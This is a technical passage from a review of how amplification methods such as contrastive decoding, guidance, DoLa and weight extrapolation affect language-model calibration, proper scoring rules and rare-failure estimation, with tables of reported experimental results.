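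On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, this method reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 0.097, though it had only a small labelled set for each subject. The method without labels did better than the one with labels for three of the four models compared. The base model doesn't have to be related to the tuned one. On medical questions, using a Gemma base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

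Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, extend the idea to free-text answers. The tuned model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. To avoid running a second model, they also train a linear map that turns the tuned model's final internal state into an approximation of the base model's. The table shows ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

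| Question set | Tuned model's own probabilities | Base model reads the answer | Linear map | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Correction using the base model removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA and MMLU. On the other three datasets, it left an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.19 to 0.30, and correction using labels worked much better.

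Taking confidence from the base model can fail badly for models that reason at length before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared two measures of confidence for five tuned Qwen3 models. One was the score the base version gave to the tuned model's response, and the other was how often 100 further responses reached the same answer. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, calibration error was 0.401 with the base model's score and 0.037 with agreement, using a version of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps. The base model did better on only one of the five question sets, WebQuestions, where its error was 0.136 against 0.204 for agreement.

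The base model also ranked the answers badly. Averaged over the question sets, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the model, which is worse than guessing. When confidence was based on agreement, the chance was 0.81 to 0.85. Rescaling that preserves order cannot repair such a ranking. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike the text that base models learned from. Tan and colleagues tested models that answer more directly, which may explain why their results were better.

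These studies recalibrated ordinary tuned models, and amplification would probably make recalibration harder. Amplification favours answers that are less likely under the base model, so the amplified model and the base model would agree on fewer questions, leaving Luo and colleagues' method with fewer questions to calibrate on.

### Learning from agreement between answers

Generating 100 responses to every question is too slow for most uses, so Zollo and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer. For each unlabelled question in the calibration set, the model answers twice, and the program records only whether the two answers agree. Isotonic regression then estimates how often answers with a given token probability agree with a second answer. After this step, the model needs to answer each new question only once. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the method reduced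 average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. A version that learned from correctness labels reached 0.051.

Agreement is only a substitute for correctness, since a model that repeats the same mistake will give matching answers. It is less reliable with amplified models, because amplification raises agreement directly without making the answer any more likely to be right. Zollo and colleagues' method allows the second answer to come from a different sampling distribution, so the amplified model could give the first answer and the unamplified target the second. Agreement would then reflect the target's uncertainty.

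A correction can also fail on new kinds of questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the curve on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, the correction raised average ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. For general knowledge questions, a curve from a different set still reduced ECE from 0.290 to 0.180. Assistants answer questions on almost every subject, so a correction that worked in testing may not work in use.

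### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs without amplification

Safety researchers face a related problem when they use amplification to find rare failures. They can measure how often the amplified model fails, but they want to know how often the ordinary model does. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, amplifies away from the safety training until failures become common, then uses the results to estimate the failure rates of the original model (α = 0) and the safety-trained one (α = −1).

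In their main example, they train Qwen3-8B to write code that always takes the same time to compare two secret passwords. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Measuring the failure rate directly for both versions takes a few hundred thousand replies.

ALE first generates unlabelled replies at various strengths and measures how far each amplified distribution has moved from the original model. It uses these distances to estimate a strength at which the failure rate is high enough to measure but hasn't begun to level off, which was α = 4.5 in the example. The researchers then generated 1,024 replies at that strength, and 124 of them (about 12%) were failures.

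The next step is to find how steeply the failure rate changes with α. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing replies, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over sampled failures, of the slope of each reply's log-probability. For one reply, that slope is

sum over its tokens of (the token's difference d − the average d at that step),

where the average uses the amplified probabilities. The program has already computed everything in this formula while generating the replies, so it needs no measurements at other strengths.

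Finally, ALE extends a straight line back from the measured point:

log rate at β = log rate at α* + (β − α*) × slope,

where α* is the strength used for the measurement and β is the strength of interest. If the slope in the example were 1.5, a rate of 12% at α = 4.5 would imply about 1.4 failures in 10,000 replies for the original model and 3 in 100,000 for the safety-trained one. Small errors in the slope matter a great deal over this distance. An error of 0.2 would change the second estimate by a factor of three.

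Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct measurements. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. For longer pieces of code, where a model can fail in several ways, one estimate was 12% of the measured rate and another was five times too high.

The method's main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between the measured point and the rate being estimated. This was approximately true in the tests, but nothing guarantees it. The method also needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, a fixed rule for deciding what counts as a failure, and safety training that changed how often the failure occurs. All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short programming tasks.

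*Importance sampling* gives a second estimate from the same replies without using the straight line. It weights each failure by how probable that reply is under the ordinary model compared with the amplified one. This is similar to undoing amplification with both models' probabilities, and it gives the right answer on average. But it can count only the kinds of failure that amplification produces. In one test, the amplified model never wrote the failing programs that the safety-trained model did, and importance sampling gave 1.3% of the measured rate, while the straight line gave 131%. Where amplification had produced nearly all the kinds of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate.

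Two earlier methods also greatly reduce the sampling needed. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measure the failure rate at several points between a model and a less safe version, then extend the trend. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to deliberately unsafe versions of a model, and matches direct measurement with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

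These methods correct an evaluator's estimate of how often something happens, but they don't change the replies. An evaluator could use ALE in the same way to estimate how often the ordinary model admits that it is unsure, even if the amplified model almost never does. A user of the amplified model would still read the confident replies. Rescaling probabilities doesn't change the replies either, because the probabilities are calculated alongside an answer. A developer can display them or use them to withhold doubtful answers, but the word "certainly" stays in the text unless something also changes how the assistant writes.

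## What proper scoring rules predict about when confidence becomes excessive

The arguments about double counting and missing confidence conflict on whether the difference between the models still contains evidence that the target hasn't used. For any particular pair of models, we can use the log score to settle this by comparing two averages.

### How the log score depends on the amplification strength

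Amplification gives each candidate u a log-probability of log p_M(u) + α d(u) − log Z_α. The expected log score is minus this, averaged over what actually happens:

loss(α) = target's loss − α × (true average of d) + log Z_α.

The true average weights each candidate's d by how often that candidate turns out to be right. Z_α is the sum of p_M(u) × exp(α d(u)) over all candidates, and differentiating its logarithm gives the average of d under the amplified probabilities. The slope of the loss is therefore

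amplified model's average of d − true average of d,

and differentiating again gives the curvature, which is the variance of d under the amplified probabilities.

A variance is never negative, so the loss is U-shaped and has at most one lowest point. (If d is the same for every candidate, the variance is zero and α has no effect.) At the best α, the amplified model's average of d equals the true average. If the model's average is higher, α is too large.

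Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* for any function f of a text, when a model's probabilities are multiplied by exp(αf) and rescaled. Setting f = d turns their adjusted model into an amplified one, though they don't discuss amplification. Their lemma also shows that the improvement at the best α is at least the square of the gap between the two averages at α = 0, divided by twice the largest variance.

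Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same kind of argument for base models, which should have no easy gains in log score left after training. They take every response whose probability exceeds a threshold and multiply those probabilities by a common factor. The size of the loss's slope then equals the gap between how often the model produces such responses and how often they occur in real text, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no gap. They note that this is a weaker condition than a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold. A zero slope along d is similarly weak, since it shows only that the target is right on average in one direction.

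### The implied lead and the actual lead

At α = 0, both averages have a simple meaning. The target's average of d is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, which is how far the target would beat the reference on the log score if the target's probabilities were correct. The true average of d is how far the target does beat it. Substituting the definition of d into the slope therefore gives

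slope at α = 0 = implied lead − actual lead.

The best α is positive if the target beats the reference by more than the target's own probabilities imply, and negative if by less. We can check this without running the amplified model, using only the two models' probabilities on a set of questions with known answers.

In the running example, the target assigns an answer a probability of 0.80 and the reference assigns it 0.60. The implied lead is 0.092 nats (the unit for natural-log scores). The actual lead is also 0.092 if such answers are right 80% of the time. It rises to 0.204 if they are right 91.4% of the time and falls to −0.007 if they are right 70% of the time, where the reference scores slightly better than the target. The table shows the expected log score in each case (lower is better).

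| α | Confidence | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% | Right 91.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the reference) | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| −0.5 | 0.710 | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.419 |
| 0 (the target) | 0.800 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.342 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.705 | 0.518 | 0.303 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.800 | 0.563 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.966 | 1.039 | 0.704 | 0.322 |

The best values of α in the three cases are −0.55, 0 and 1. The models' probabilities are identical in all three, so only the record of right and wrong answers can show which case applies.

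### When the target has already used the evidence

If the target can't be improved along d, the slope at α = 0 is zero and only the curvature matters. A small push then costs about

α²/2 × variance of d.

The proof for nested information covers this case. In the example, d is 0.288 for the favoured answer and −0.693 for the other, and its variance under the target is 0.154. At α = 0.1 the formula gives an added loss of 0.00077 nats, and the exact figure is 0.00075. At α = 1 the formula gives 0.077, and the exact figure is 0.063. The formula overestimates the loss from larger pushes here because the variance shrinks as the favoured answer's probability approaches 1, falling to 0.075 by α = 1.

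Slight amplification of a well-calibrated target is therefore almost free, but doubling α roughly quadruples the cost.

Braverman and colleagues measured something close to this case. For an LSTM, an older type of language model, they trained second models that could see only the last 5 to 30 words. They multiplied the LSTM's probabilities by a power of the second model's and looked for the best power. It was between −0.023 and 0.004 for every length they tried, so the second models could correct almost nothing in the LSTM's predictions. This test covers only half of amplification, which also raises the target's own probabilities to the power 1 + α. The best α would also be zero if no change of temperature improved the target.

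Guidance can do harm in the same way when the prompt gives no reason to favour one outcome. *CaliBench* (2026) found that a video model's dice rolls were miscalibrated at its default guidance strength, and that reducing the guidance could fix this but left fewer videos that could be scored.

### When training has inflated the difference

If tuning has made the target overconfident along d, the loss has a positive slope at α = 0, so even a small push increases it in proportion to α. In the 70% column, moving from α = 0 to α = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0106 nats, about 14 times as much as the same push in the 80% column.

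Reward training can produce a much larger slope. In the earlier example of training that rewards only correctness, the starting model assigns an answer a probability of 0.70, the tuned model assigns it 0.992, and the answer is right 70% of the time. The implied lead exceeds the actual lead by 1.17 nats. The tuned model's log score is 1.46, and amplification at α = 1 worsens it to 2.65. The best α is −1, which restores the starting model and its score of 0.61.

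More generally, if tuning changes the log-odds by a justified amount g plus an inflation b, the best α on questions that are all alike is

−b / (g + b).

If half of the change is inflation, the best α is −0.5. This assumes that inflation and knowledge point the same way.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. The best α for such a pair of models should be negative, unless the tuned model also learned enough to justify its extra confidence.

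### When the target reacts too little

A target that has moved only part of the way towards the evidence has a negative slope at α = 0, so amplification improves its log score. In the 91.4% column, α = 1 is exactly right and improves the score by 0.049 nats, more than the 0.026 that the lemma guarantees. Beyond α = 1 the improvement shrinks, and a large enough α makes the amplified model worse than the target.

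The same increase from 0.80 to 0.914 is therefore a mistake in one column and a correction in another. The sign of implied lead minus actual lead shows whether double counting or missing confidence dominates for a given pair of models and set of questions.

However, that sign describes an average. Suppose half of the questions belong in the 70% column and half in the 91.4% column. The best single α is close to zero, although the target is overconfident on one half and underconfident on the other. If the halves come from different subjects, someone could fit a separate α for each, but no correction can help if nothing distinguishes them.

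Estimating the best α doesn't take much data in a simple case. With 1,000 labelled questions like those in the worked example, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.08.

### Why other measures can prefer a different α

When all the questions are alike, the same α is best under every proper scoring rule, because each rule gives its best score when the confidence equals the true frequency. With a mixture of questions, the best α can depend on the rule.

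ECE can miss an improvement in resolution. Suppose the target gives its answers a probability of 0.80 on two equally common kinds of question. On the first kind, the reference gives those answers 0.60, and they are right 90% of the time. On the second, the reference gives them 0.90, and they are right 70% of the time. The target's ECE is zero because 80% of its answers are right overall.

| | Confidence | ECE | Log score | Accuracy |
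|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.80 on both kinds | 0 | 0.500 | 80% |
| Amplified, α = 0.73 | 0.89 and 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.468 | 80% |

Amplification separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones, and the log score rewards this. ECE gets slightly worse because neither of the new probabilities is exactly right. Accuracy doesn't change, because the same answers remain the most probable for any α between about −1.4 and 1.7.

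Tomov and colleagues explain that the loss from a proper scoring rule splits into a part caused by miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, and a part that remains because the predictions don't separate different cases well enough. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the first part. They also found that a model's ECE was mostly uncorrelated with how much recalibration improved its choice of answers.

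The α that maximises accuracy can be much larger than the α that gives the best log score. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 questions are like the worked example, and the target is right on 80% of them. On the other 100, the target gives answer A a probability of 0.45, the reference gives it 0.40, and A is right 60% of the time. At α = 1, the probability of A rises just above 0.50, so A becomes the answer and overall accuracy improves from 76% to 78%. But the same α makes the other 900 answers overconfident, and the log score worsens by 0.054 nats. The best α for the log score is only about 0.02. A developer who tunes α on a benchmark that only counts right answers would choose a value near 1 or above and wouldn't see that the log score had worsened.

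### How small pushes add up over a long answer

The log score of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log scores, so the effect of amplification on the score also adds up across tokens. If all the tokens are alike, a longer answer multiplies the slope and the curvature by the same number. Length therefore changes how much a bad α worsens the score, but not which α is best.

Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain under both models and add almost no extra log loss. Suppose that 50 tokens involve a real choice, each like the worked example with a true frequency of 0.80. At α = 1, the total extra loss is 50 × 0.063, or about 3.1 nats, so the amplified model gives a typical realistic text about 1/23 of the probability that the target does. The probability of the text that takes the favoured option every time rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 88.

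A model has *entropy calibration*, a form of calibration for whole texts, if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on text that people wrote. The entropy measures the model's uncertainty as it writes. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the model is underconfident, and its text tends to become incoherent. If it is lower, the model is overconfident and tends to repeat itself.

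Braverman and colleagues found that older models' entropy was too high. When GPT-2 predicted real text, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 24 equally likely words at each step. When it continued its own text for long enough, this rose to about 61. They also proved that a model can be very accurate at predicting each next word and still drift far from the correct entropy. In their worst case, a model writes perfectly but has a small chance at every step of switching permanently to random words, so it will switch if the text is long enough.

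In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether this problem disappears in larger models. They measured base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on encyclopaedia articles, stories and programming problems. Entropy still rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on real text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models did little better on articles and stories, and moderately better on code. They suggest that models occasionally generate something they saw only once in training, which leads to errors in the text that follows. Because language always contains more rare things to learn, this source of error shrinks very slowly as training data grows. At a rate typical of their text data, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data.

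Base models are underconfident over long texts, which is an argument for some sharpening. But when Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.80, which corresponds to α between about 0.05 and 0.25 with a uniform reference, entropy fell and the log score on real text got worse. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

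The loss formula explains how both findings can be true. When a program scores the next token of a real text, everything before that token is also real. When the model writes, it has to continue its own earlier mistakes. For adjustments to whole texts, the slope at α = 0 is

slope on real text + (divergence on the target's own text − divergence on real text),

where the divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's and the reference's next-token predictions. The first term can be zero while the second isn't. With a uniform reference, the divergence is lower where the target's entropy is higher, so a model whose entropy rises as it writes would benefit from a positive α applied to whole texts, even if no α improves its next-token predictions. With a real reference, the second term could have either sign.

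Amplification may therefore make a long passage more coherent while making each token's probability less accurate. The gains in coherence from contrastive decoding don't show that its token probabilities are calibrated.

### Amplifying tokens is different from amplifying whole answers

To amplify whole answers, a program would multiply each answer's probability by exp(α × the sum of its tokens' differences), then rescale once over all possible answers. If the program instead rescales at every token, it divides each answer's weight by the product of that answer's Z values. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for temperature sharpening, the two procedures agree only if this product is the same for every answer. The same algebra applies to amplification with any reference.

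*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a small example of the difference. Its probabilities add up to 0.90, so they are rescaled here to add up to 1. A model can begin its answer with a or b. Only one complete answer begins with a, and it has a probability of 0.444. Two begin with b, each with a probability of 0.278. With a uniform reference and α = 1, both procedures square the probabilities, but at different points.

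| | Begins with a | Begins with b |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Amplified token by token | 0.390 | 0.610 |
| Amplified as whole answers | 0.561 | 0.439 |

Token-by-token amplification favours b because more probability lies behind it. Whole-answer amplification favours a because it leads to the most probable single answer.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that a program writing one token at a time would need to add a look-ahead term to each token's logit to get whole answers exactly right. This term depends on all the ways the text could continue after that token. Ordinary amplification leaves it out because there are too many continuations to add up. Cao and colleagues prove that a similar term, based on the entropy of the text still to come, could correct a model's entropy without worsening its log score. They describe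 their procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

The distinction can affect accuracy. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate whole-answer sharpening. One mathematics model, already tuned on rewards, improved from 47.1% to 51.5% on a set of competition problems after this training, whereas lowering its temperature had not changed its score. But the sharpening procedure gave right and wrong answers about equal weight on average. In eleven measurements, correct answers' share of the weight was within half a percentage point of their share of all answers.

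Amplifying whole answers isn't necessarily better for calibration either. If the two answers that begin with b are different wordings of the same claim, that claim has a probability of 0.556 under the target. Amplifying whole answers lowers this to 0.439 and makes the other claim more likely, only because the other claim has a single wording. Someone who measures confidence by grouping repeated answers by meaning would see the most likely claim change without any new evidence.

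It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compared a token-by-token method with a version that used more compute to correct it towards whole answers, and found that the correction mostly changed the surface form of the output rather than task performance. The comparison didn't measure calibration, so it doesn't show that the two methods produce the same confidence.

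## What experiments have measured

The most direct experiment would amplify an assistant's token probabilities at a range of strengths (α) and plot its expected calibration error (ECE) against α. For multiple-choice questions this would take little compute, because the amplified probabilities for every α can be calculated from one saved set of both models' logits. None of the studies below reports such a plot. One measured calibration error but amplified the models' weights instead of their token probabilities. The others amplified token probabilities but measured something related to calibration, such as entropy, perplexity or how well uncertainty ranks the answers.

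### Amplifying the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer can amplify the change in them directly:

new weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights).

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ = 2 applies the weight change from tuning twice. This method resembles the amplification formula with λ = 1 + α, but it combines the models' weights instead of their predictions.

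Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. The table shows their results on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each.

| λ | BBH: accuracy | ECE | Sum | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 54.3% | 0.022 | 0.57 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 0.45 |
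| 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.147 | 0.76 | 44.0% | 0.266 | 0.71 |
| 1 (tuned) | 63.3% | 0.325 | 0.96 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 0.401 | 0.97 | 29.5% | 0.608 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.612 | 0.93 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 0.79 |

The sum of accuracy and ECE estimates the model's average confidence. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident in every group of answers, because ECE then equals average confidence minus accuracy. If some groups are underconfident, the estimate is too high. It seems to work well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it gives 39% for the base model and 93% for the tuned one. Hu and colleagues report that average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

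Calibration worsens as λ increases from 0 to 2, but for different reasons before and after the tuned model (λ = 1). Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, tuning raises accuracy on BBH by 9 points but confidence by about 39. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, calibration worsens mainly because the model can no longer do the tasks but remains almost as confident, with accuracy falling by almost 32 points. On MMLU-Pro, confidence at λ = 2 drops to about 0.79, but accuracy is barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

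Most of the damage occurs at larger values of λ. At λ = 1.1, accuracy on BBH is still 62.8% and ECE has risen only to 0.339. By λ = 2, the model follows 10% of the instructions in a precise instruction-following test, down from 77%, and solves fewer than 1% of the hardest problems in a mathematics set, down from 56%.

This may apply only partly to amplifying token probabilities. For a very small change in weights, the logits change almost in proportion, so the two kinds of amplification nearly agree, but over a full tuning step they can differ. Amplifying token probabilities combines the outputs of two working models, while doubling the tuning step creates a third network that nobody trained. Liu and colleagues amplified token probabilities and found that their summarisation models remained competitive with retrained ones for λ as high as 10. The two methods should also affect confidence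 differently. The token formula raises the probability of any answer that is more probable under the tuned model than under the base model, so it would probably have pushed an average confidence of 0.96 closer to 1.

Moving back towards the base model improved calibration. On MMLU-Pro, the model halfway between the two was more accurate than the tuned model and had half its calibration error. On BBH, the halfway model was 1.6 points less accurate than the tuned model, but its ECE was less than half as large. On SimBench, where models predict how groups of people will split across the answers to a survey question, the base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best mixture 20.4. These results fit the prediction that the best α is negative for models whose tuning inflated their confidence, although ECE can't show which value would give the best log score. The halfway model was worse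 at following instructions, and followed only 46% of the precise ones.

The results near λ = 1 need some caution. On MMLU-Pro, ECE rose by 0.10 between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 (from 0.431 to 0.533), but by only 0.015 between λ = 1 and λ = 1.1 (to 0.548). A steady change in weights is hard to reconcile with this pattern, and the mixtures may have differed from the officially released model in some other way. The break is even sharper for Llama-3.1-8B. At λ = 0.9, its ECE on BBH was 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the tuned model, but it followed only 39% of the precise instructions, compared with 73%.

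The inflation occurred in seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 before tuning to between 0.33 and 0.66 after it, while accuracy changed by no more than 3 points.

### Does uncertainty still pick out the bad answers?

Recalibration can correct overconfident probabilities only if those probabilities still rank the answers usefully. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether the ranking remains useful under several decoding methods, including contrastive decoding and DoLa, which both change token probabilities.

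The experiments used the *prediction–rejection ratio* to measure how well a model's uncertainty separates its better answers from its worse ones. Researchers discard the model's answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average quality of those that remain. If the uncertainty is informative, the average rises. The ratio compares this rise with the one from an ideal order, which would discard the worst answers first. A score of 100 matches the ideal order, a score near 0 is no better than a random order, and a negative score means that the better answers tend to be discarded first. Because the score depends only on the order of the answers, temperature scaling can't undo a fall in it.

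The table gives the scores for Llama2-7B-Chat, with uncertainty measured as the negative log-probability of the whole answer. BLEU, Comet and AlignScore are automatic measures of translation quality.

| Task | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 63.0 | 16.0 | 61.2 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 38.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 |
| The same, Comet | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
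| The same, AlignScore | 19.0 | 50.4 | 16.7 |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | −11.0 | −7.2 | −14.8 |

The Python results come from only 164 problems, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. On the other tasks, contrastive decoding appears to make the ranking of trivia answers much worse and the ranking of translations better, but both results need qualification.

### Why the trivia result says little about amplification

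Hashimoto and colleagues define the contrastive score as (1 − β) times the target's logit minus β times the reference's, and tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9. When β is below 0.5, this is the standard formula with

α = β / (1 − 2β),

followed by a temperature of 1 / (1 − 2β). A β of 0.1 therefore means α = 0.125 and a temperature of 1.25, while a β of 0.3 means α = 0.75 and a temperature of 2.5. At β = 0.5, only the difference between the models is left.

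When β is above 0.5, the program subtracts more of the reference than it adds of the target, so an answer that both models favor equally becomes less likely. The trivia result for Llama2-7B-Chat used β = 0.7. At that setting, with two possible answers, one that both models gave a probability of 0.80 would fall to about 0.36. The quality of the answers, scored by their overlap with the correct ones, fell from 11.4 to 5.0. Subtracting more of the reference than is added of the target is a different operation from amplification, so the drop from 63 to 16 shouldn't count against amplification in general.

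The standard formula does cover the settings used for other models. For Llama3-8B-RLHF, at β = 0.3, the trivia score fell only slightly, from 20.8 to 17.8. At β = only 0.1, it fell from 67.6 to −21.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 71.4 to −9.9 for the 14-billion-parameter version. So a complete loss of ranking can occur at a contrast as weak as α = 0.125.

Part of the drop may come from how uncertainty was measured. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer, so if contrastive decoding changes the length of some answers, it can distort the ranking of answers even if each token's probability remains sensible. Hashimoto and colleagues also measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the next-token predictions, which doesn't grow with length. By that measure, the smaller Qwen model's score fell much less, from 60.9 to 48.4. But the larger model's score still fell from 66.8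 to 18.9, so length can't fully explain the drop.

### Better ranking of worse translations

Contrastive decoding made Llama2-7B-Chat's translations easier to rank but worse. Their BLEU score fell from 17.4 to 12.0 and their Comet score from 66.6 to 57.1. The average negative log-probability of a translation rose from about 6 to about 63, so the model's confidence in its output fell sharply.

These changes may well be connected. Suppose a model produces 1,000 translations of similar quality, which are hard to rank. If a new decoding method garbles 300 of them, and the model is very uncertain about those 300, discarding the most uncertain translations first removes the garbled ones. The ranking score rises because the method has created failures that are easy to spot. A user who reads every translation is worse off, and one who can reject the uncertain ones may be left with about 700 acceptable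 translations instead of 1,000.

With Llama3-8B-RLHF, the effect on translation was reversed. The score for Comet fell from 82.3 to −57.1, so the model was more certain of its worse translations. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding is highly sensitive to the choice of models. That is plausible, but several things changed at once. For Llama2, the reference was TinyLlama, a separately developed model that its makers had not tuned for chat, so the two models differed in family and tuning as well as size. For Llama3, the reference was a small tuned model from the same company. The strength of the contrast also changed. β was 0.1 to 0.3 for Llama2's translations and 0.5 for Llama3's, a setting that leaves only the difference between the two models.

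### DoLa sharpens predictions and mostly keeps their order

DoLa, which contrasts layers, had a more consistent effect. The table shows the ranking score and the average entropy of next-token predictions on trivia questions.

| Model | Entropy: greedy | DoLa | Ranking score: greedy | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.13 | 0.05 | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.41 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
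| Zephyr-7B-β | 0.44 | 0.26 | 64.9 | 63.9 |

Entropy fell by at least 40% in every case. The answers from the two Llama models improved only slightly (from 11.4 to 11.6 for Llama2), so their confidence rose without a matching gain in quality. Hashimoto and colleagues call DoLa's scores overconfident. That depends on whether the models were underconfident to begin with, but overconfidence is more likely for two chat models tuned on human preferences.

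DoLa makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves the trivia answers in nearly the same order, so it is the most promising case for recalibration. It preserved the order less well on other tasks. With entropy as the uncertainty measure, Llama2's ranking score for translation (Comet) fell from 25.0 to 17.4.

Some of the fall in entropy may come from DoLa's plausibility mask, since removing unlikely tokens lowers entropy even without a contrast. If the final layer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, the usual mask removes the second and third because both are below a tenth of 0.85. Entropy then drops from 0.53 to zero before any subtraction.

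### Guidance narrows the options

Classifier-free guidance also makes predictions sharper. Sanchez and colleagues found that it lowered mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7 across 32,902 prompts given to the base version of Falcon-7B. If these figures are in nats, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 220 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 110.

Guidance changed the order of the top tokens, which lowering the temperature does not do. With guidance, the smallest set of tokens covering 90% of the probability shared only about half its members with the set under ordinary prompting. Guidance lowered entropy to roughly that of Falcon's instruction-tuned version, but the two mostly favoured different tokens. Two models can therefore be equally confident in different predictions, and entropy alone can't show which model's confidence is justified.

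Accuracy on benchmarks gives a partial answer. At α = 0.5, all four sizes of LLaMA improved on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with the smallest rising from 73.6% to 81.3%. All four got worse on TriviaQA, where the smallest fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. The reference was given only the last token of the prompt, so guidance amplified the effect of everything before it. A passage contains a lot of evidence about its last word, which a model may well underuse, but a trivia question contains much less evidence about its answer, which the model has to recall from memory. If guidance lowered entropy on both tests, as it did for Falcon, then the models became more confident on both, even though their accuracy rose on LAMBADA and fell on TriviaQA.

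The programming tests come closest to a full sweep of α on token probabilities. These are the results for the smallest code model, sampled at a temperature of 0.2.

| α | Tasks solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

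The best α for a single attempt was 0.1, but with 100 attempts per task, the model solved about three fewer of the 164 tasks at that setting than it did without amplification. That drop alone could be due to chance, but the number of tasks solved kept falling at every higher α, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Someone who tuned α by asking people which replies they prefer might choose a much higher value. In a blind comparison, participants judged how well chatbot replies followed the instructions. They preferred guided replies most often, 75% of the time, at a guidance strength equivalent to α = 2.

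### How much probability the right answers received

Chang and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average log score. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the right answer typically received a probability of 1/8. On nine tests, they compared contrastive decoding with each target alone. The table shows six of the tests.

| Test | Pythia 6.9B: alone | Contrastive | OPT 6.7B: alone | Contrastive | Qwen1.5 4B: alone | Contrastive |
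|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.41 | 2.43 | 2.47 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 9.12 | 7.23 | 5.80 | 5.89 |
| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.21 | 4.28 |
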